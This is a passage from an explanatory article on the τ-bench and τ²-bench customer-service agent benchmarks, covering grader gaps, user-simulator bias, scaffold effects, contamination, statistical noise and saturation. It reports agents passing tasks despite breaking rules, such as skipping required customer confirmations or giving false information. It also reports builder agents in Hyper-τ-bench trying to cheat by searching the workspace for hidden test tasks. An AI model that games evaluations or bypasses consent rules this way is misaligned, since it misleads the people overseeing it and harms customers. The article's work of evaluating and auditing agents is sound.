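None of the four kinds of fix makes the grader check how an agent reached its result, so an agent can still skip a required confirmation and pass. Researchers' estimates of how often agents pass despite breaking a rule differ enormously.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) used an automatic checker called AgentPex on τ²-bench conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 58 conversations with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one breach of procedure. However, the most common breach was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which the rules forbid but a customer would hardly notice. It made up 449 of the 723 breaches the checker found across passing and failing conversations.

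The count in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) is much lower. It covers 1,368 retail trials and only two rules, both of which matter more than message format:

| Breach | Trials with the breach | Of these, trials with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up products before verifying the customer's identity | 17 | 13 |
| Changing an order's address after changing its items | 3 | 3 |

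At most 16 trials, or just over 1%, therefore earned full marks despite one of these breaches. In the three address cases, the agent made the two changes in the wrong order, but the tool accepted them and the final database matched the key. The low rate is reassuring about these two rules, but it doesn't cover the confirmation rule that worried Yao and colleagues. None of the retail scoring criteria checks whether the customer gave valid consent.

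Replaying the tool calls would catch a wrong order but miss breaches in the conversation itself. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls passes of this kind "corrupt success" and points out that an audit can confirm that an agent used the right tools with the right parameters and still miss that it gave the customer false information. The benchmark *CXBench* (October 2026) grades the process separately from the outcome, including whether the agent made required disclosures and avoided misleading promises. With two grades, an agent that returned Mei Davis's water bottle without waiting for her to say yes could pass on the outcome and fail on the process.

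## Can scores be compared, and do they still tell models apart?

Even when the grading is correct, a model's score also depends on the second model that plays the customer, the prompts and code around the agent, and some luck in each run. Critics argue that these factors can shift a score by as much as the gaps between models, and that at least one domain has become so easy that its scores no longer distinguish models.

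### The simulated customer

When Barres and colleagues published τ²-bench, they checked the user simulator by having two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators looked for turns where the customer departed from its instructions, misused a tool or wrote something unnatural, and found such errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most of these errors were harmless, but in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations, the simulator made the task impossible, for example by asking for something that contradicted the customer's goal.

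Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. The overall fall in errors is large enough to believe, but the 6% is only three of 50 conversations.

If those rates applied to every entry, a perfect agent would score about 87% on airline tasks, 88% on retail and 94% on telecom. Several agents now score about 99% on telecom, so the simulators in those runs must have spoiled a far smaller share of tasks than in the 2025 sample.

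A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still be easier to deal with than a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people playing the customers in the 165 original retail and airline tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

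Differences between the human and simulated customers in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of the human customers' turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers at once and rarely expressed anger. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. It may not be simple to fix, since prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human customers made some of its behavior more realistic but made it less like them overall.

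The participants, rather than the agent, probably caused some of the 14-point gap. They were acting out written instructions, and a participant who forgot a request or chose the wrong card would leave the database different from the answer key. In 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Participants' mistakes could explain this, as could the faulty answer keys in the original tasks.

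For a leaderboard, it matters more whether testing with real customers would change the order of the models. Zhou and colleagues can't answer that because their human study used only one agent. They recommend comparing agents on simulators first, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds.

The choice of simulator can certainly change a score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. They ran each pairing three times:

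| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o's success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

Sonnet 4.5 may be better at simulating customers, or it may have seen τ-bench tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't easily separate the two explanations. Either way, Sierra lets entrants use different simulators, so two entries nine points apart in retail could be the same agent tested with different simulators.

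Seshadri and colleagues also recruited human customers for 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels by how many of five simulated runs GPT-4o completed successfully, from none to all five, so its average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, its average was not much lower, at 45.2%. The differences within levels were larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs. The first result is partly a selection effect, because the agent failed some of those tasks all five times through bad luck. Bad luck doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, though that result rests on only three tasks.

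The agent also did better with some people than with others, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer can't show. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points.

### Scaffolds, prompts and hosts

Princeton's airline leaderboard lists OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, at both 56% and 18%. The model scored 56% with a scaffold called TAU-bench Tool Calling and 18% with the HAL Generalist Agent, according to Princeton's page *o4-mini High (April 2025)*. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the site, describes the HAL Generalist Agent as a general-purpose scaffold that keeps the same setup for programming, science and customer service.

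It would be natural to conclude that the generalist scaffold is just worse, but it isn't worse for every model:

| Model | Tool Calling | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini High | 56% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 56% |

o4-mini beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12 points with the first scaffold but loses by 38 with the second. Each score comes from one run of 50 tasks, so luck could explain the 12-point lead but not the 38-point one. The ranking of these models therefore depends partly on how well each suits the scaffold used.

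Labs also used different prompts to get their published scores, as Kapoor and colleagues found when they traced the airline results. Anthropic added instructions to the airline policy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make better use of a "planning" tool, and for Claude Opus 4.1 it added encouragement to reason between tool calls. The developers of GLM-4.5 tested GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with an "optimized" user simulator, while OpenAI reported a score for o4-mini without custom tools or prompting.

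A launch table that puts Anthropic's score beside OpenAI's compares a model that had extra help with one that didn't. The help isn't improper, since a business that deploys Claude would also adjust the prompt until it worked well. Sierra labels such scores "custom" on taubench.com, but the label doesn't appear when a lab copies the score into an announcement.

Two runs with the same model name and prompts may not use the same model. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name that customers' software used. They also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts, could send one request to a host running a model at 8-bit precision and the next to a host running it at 4-bit, which is cheaper and less exact.

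OpenRouter, which has access to a great many models, now runs Sierra's airline tasks continuously, mainly to find out which hosts are serving a model badly. It says on its page *τ²-Bench: Airline* that it chose the tasks "so we can assess provider variance and not model capability".

### Exposure to the test

In December 2025, Princeton withdrew a scaffold because its worked examples included test tasks. The scaffold had come from Sierra's own code repository. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it when an automated reading of the logs revealed the problem, and they threw out all the results.

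The leak may not have helped much. o4-mini High scored 60% with the leaked examples and 56% with the Tool Calling scaffold, a difference of two tasks. The leak is still a flaw, since another model might have copied the examples more effectively, but the result suggests that a few solved tasks in the prompt distort scores less than training on the domains themselves.

Researchers have done such training openly. According to Barres and colleagues, the APIGen-MT project aimed to fine-tune agents for τ-bench. It generated blueprints, which are sequences of interdependent tool calls, and then simulated a conversation around each one. A model trained this way can benefit without ever seeing a test task. It can learn in training that this particular shop allows one return or exchange per order, or which tool has to come last, while τ-bench expects an agent to work these out from an unfamiliar policy.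 Its score would still show that it can do the job at that shop, but would be weaker evidence that it could do the same job at another company.

Accidental exposure is harder to rule out. Sierra's tasks have been public since June 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them through web data. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their study partly because the May 2024 version predates the benchmark.

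### How much is luck?

Suppose a model passes half of the 50 airline tasks, with one attempt at each. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 percentage points. For the gap between two such models it is about 10 points, so the gap has to approach 20 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. All 26 entries in Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* table rest on a single run, and the first thirteen lie between 56% and 44%. Their order means very little.

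Sierra's four trials per task help with only part of this. An agent can be lucky on a particular attempt, and it can also be lucky in the tasks that Sierra happened to write. If an agent has a chance $p_i$ of solving task $i$, and makes $n$ attempts at each of $T$ tasks, the squared standard error of its score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\text{variance of } p_i + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{n}\right)$$

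Running more trials per task shrinks only the second term. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, the first term is zero, and four trials cut the standard error from 7 points to 3.5. If it always passes the same half of the tasks, the second term is zero and the standard error stays at 7, because the extra trials repeat the results of the first trial.

Real agents fall in between, and we can estimate where from pass^2, which estimates the average of $p_i^2$. In Sierra's 2024 airline table, GPT-4o with the "Act" scaffold had a pass^1 of 36.5% and a pass^2 of 21.7%. Those scores give a standard error of about 6.8 points with one trial per task and 4.9 with four. More trials could not bring it below 4.1 points, so Sierra would have to write more airline tasks to reduce it further.

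Comparing two models task by task removes some of the remaining noise, since both face the same easy and hard tasks. If one model passes 28 of the 50 tasks and another passes 22, the gap is 12 points. When the scores are treated as independent, that gap has a standard error of 10 points and could easily be chance. But if the models get the same result on 42 tasks, and the first alone passes seven of the other eight while the second alone passes one, the standard error falls to about 5.4 points. The 12-point lead then looks fairly convincing, although it still rests on only eight tasks. If the models' results had differed on 26 tasks instead, comparing them task by task would not have reduced the standard error.

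Readers can do this for entries on taubench.com that include trajectories, but not for a percentage in a launch post. Kapoor and colleagues give cost as their reason for single runs, which is reasonable on some benchmarks, but Sierra's text tasks are fairly cheap. Barres and colleagues spent about $40 to run every retail, airline and telecom task once with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer.

### Saturation in telecom

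More careful statistics can't separate models that pass nearly every task. In June 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks, and the strongest models in Sierra's paper passed about half. The testing firm Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page now shows JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 tied at 99.1%, with GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%.

On telecom, a score of 99.1% corresponds to 113 of the 114 tasks, and the gap between first and third place is about a third of a task. GLM-5.2 is a later generation than GLM-4.7-Flash, and "Flash" usually means a smaller, faster version of a model. If the two differ in ability, telecom scores no longer show it.

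Pass^k does not restore the spread in scores either. An agent that fails 0.9% of attempts will, on average, fail at least one of four attempts on at most 3.6% of tasks, so its pass^4 must be above 96%.

Better models surely account for much of the rise, but the telecom tasks have also been public throughout. Sierra has an unusually good way to check how much that matters. It could run the leading models on a fresh sample from the 2,171 generated tasks that the benchmark doesn't use. A sharp drop would point to memorized tasks. (A model that had memorized the telecom policy would still do well, so a steady score wouldn't settle everything.)

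### Sierra's harder tests

Sierra's answer to saturation has been to add new tests, and these have more room:

| Test | Best score at release | Latest best score | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom (June 2025) | about 50% | 99.1% | 1 point |
| Banking (March 2026) | 25.5% | 51.3% | 49 points |
| Voice (March 2026) | 38% in realistic conditions | 67% | 33 points |
| Hyper-τ-bench (September 2026) | 23.9% | 23.9% | 76 points |

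Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) designed the banking domain because most benchmarks tested document search and tool use separately. An agent handling a disputed transaction, for example, may have to find the dispute policy among the 698 documents, work out whether the customer is due a temporary credit, freeze the card and open the dispute, all in the right order.

Finding the documents was the smaller part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, the best result rose from about 25% to only 40%. The other 60% of attempts failed because the agent misunderstood the documents or didn't carry out what they required.

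Artificial Analysis's latest top score is about double the best score at release, though the corrected grader may account for some of the increase. Telecom scores rose from about 50% to saturation in roughly a year, and banking scores could do the same.

Even when the top scores leave room for improvement, a test may not separate the leading models. The top three banking scores are about as close together as the top three in telecom, though the models may well be failing different tasks. Comparing banking scores also requires keeping the search method the same, because Sierra found that models did better when they could explore the documents freely through a command line than when they had to use a conventional semantic search. Some models also took nine times as long as others to reach a similar score, and a customer waiting for an answer would notice that delay more than a few points of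 accuracy.

In the realistic version of Sierra's voice test, the caller has an accent and speaks over a bad line from a noisy café. At release, the three voice systems Sierra tested passed 26% to 38% of tasks in these conditions and 31% to 51% with clean audio. Text models passed about 54% without reasoning and 85% with it. Many failures began when the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't verify the caller, which kept it from completing the task.

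It is unclear which of these conditions xAI's 67% from April should be compared with. It would put voice ahead of the 54% for text without reasoning, yet Barres wrote in May that voice agents had closed "most of the gap" to such models. The 67% may have been for clean audio, which would explain the discrepancy and leave more than 33 points of room for improvement on realistic calls. Either way, the room for improvement helps rank voice systems but doesn't help anyone choose between two text models.

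Sierra's newest test, the τ^τ-bench benchmark, which it calls *Hyper-τ-bench*, measures how well a model builds an agent rather than how well it acts as one. The builder works from a simulated company's records and can question a simulated client. Sierra then tests the finished agent on tasks the builder never saw. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of these tasks. With help from an engineer who knew the business, the same class of model reached 82.2%, so most of the remaining tasks are solvable.

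The builders failed mostly because they gathered too little information. In banking, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. In tasks where about 20 to 25 of the requirements were known only to the client, they asked at most four questions. Two builds exceeded their budget per conversation and scored zero after the penalty. In 17% to 42% of runs, the builder tried to cheat at least once, such as by searching the workspace for the hidden tasks, but no attempt succeeded.

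Scaffolds and prompts matter here at least as much as in the original benchmark. The 23.9% score came from Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at its maximum reasoning setting. Sierra also reports that one sentence of advice on structuring the agent raised one builder's telecom score from 31% to 67%.
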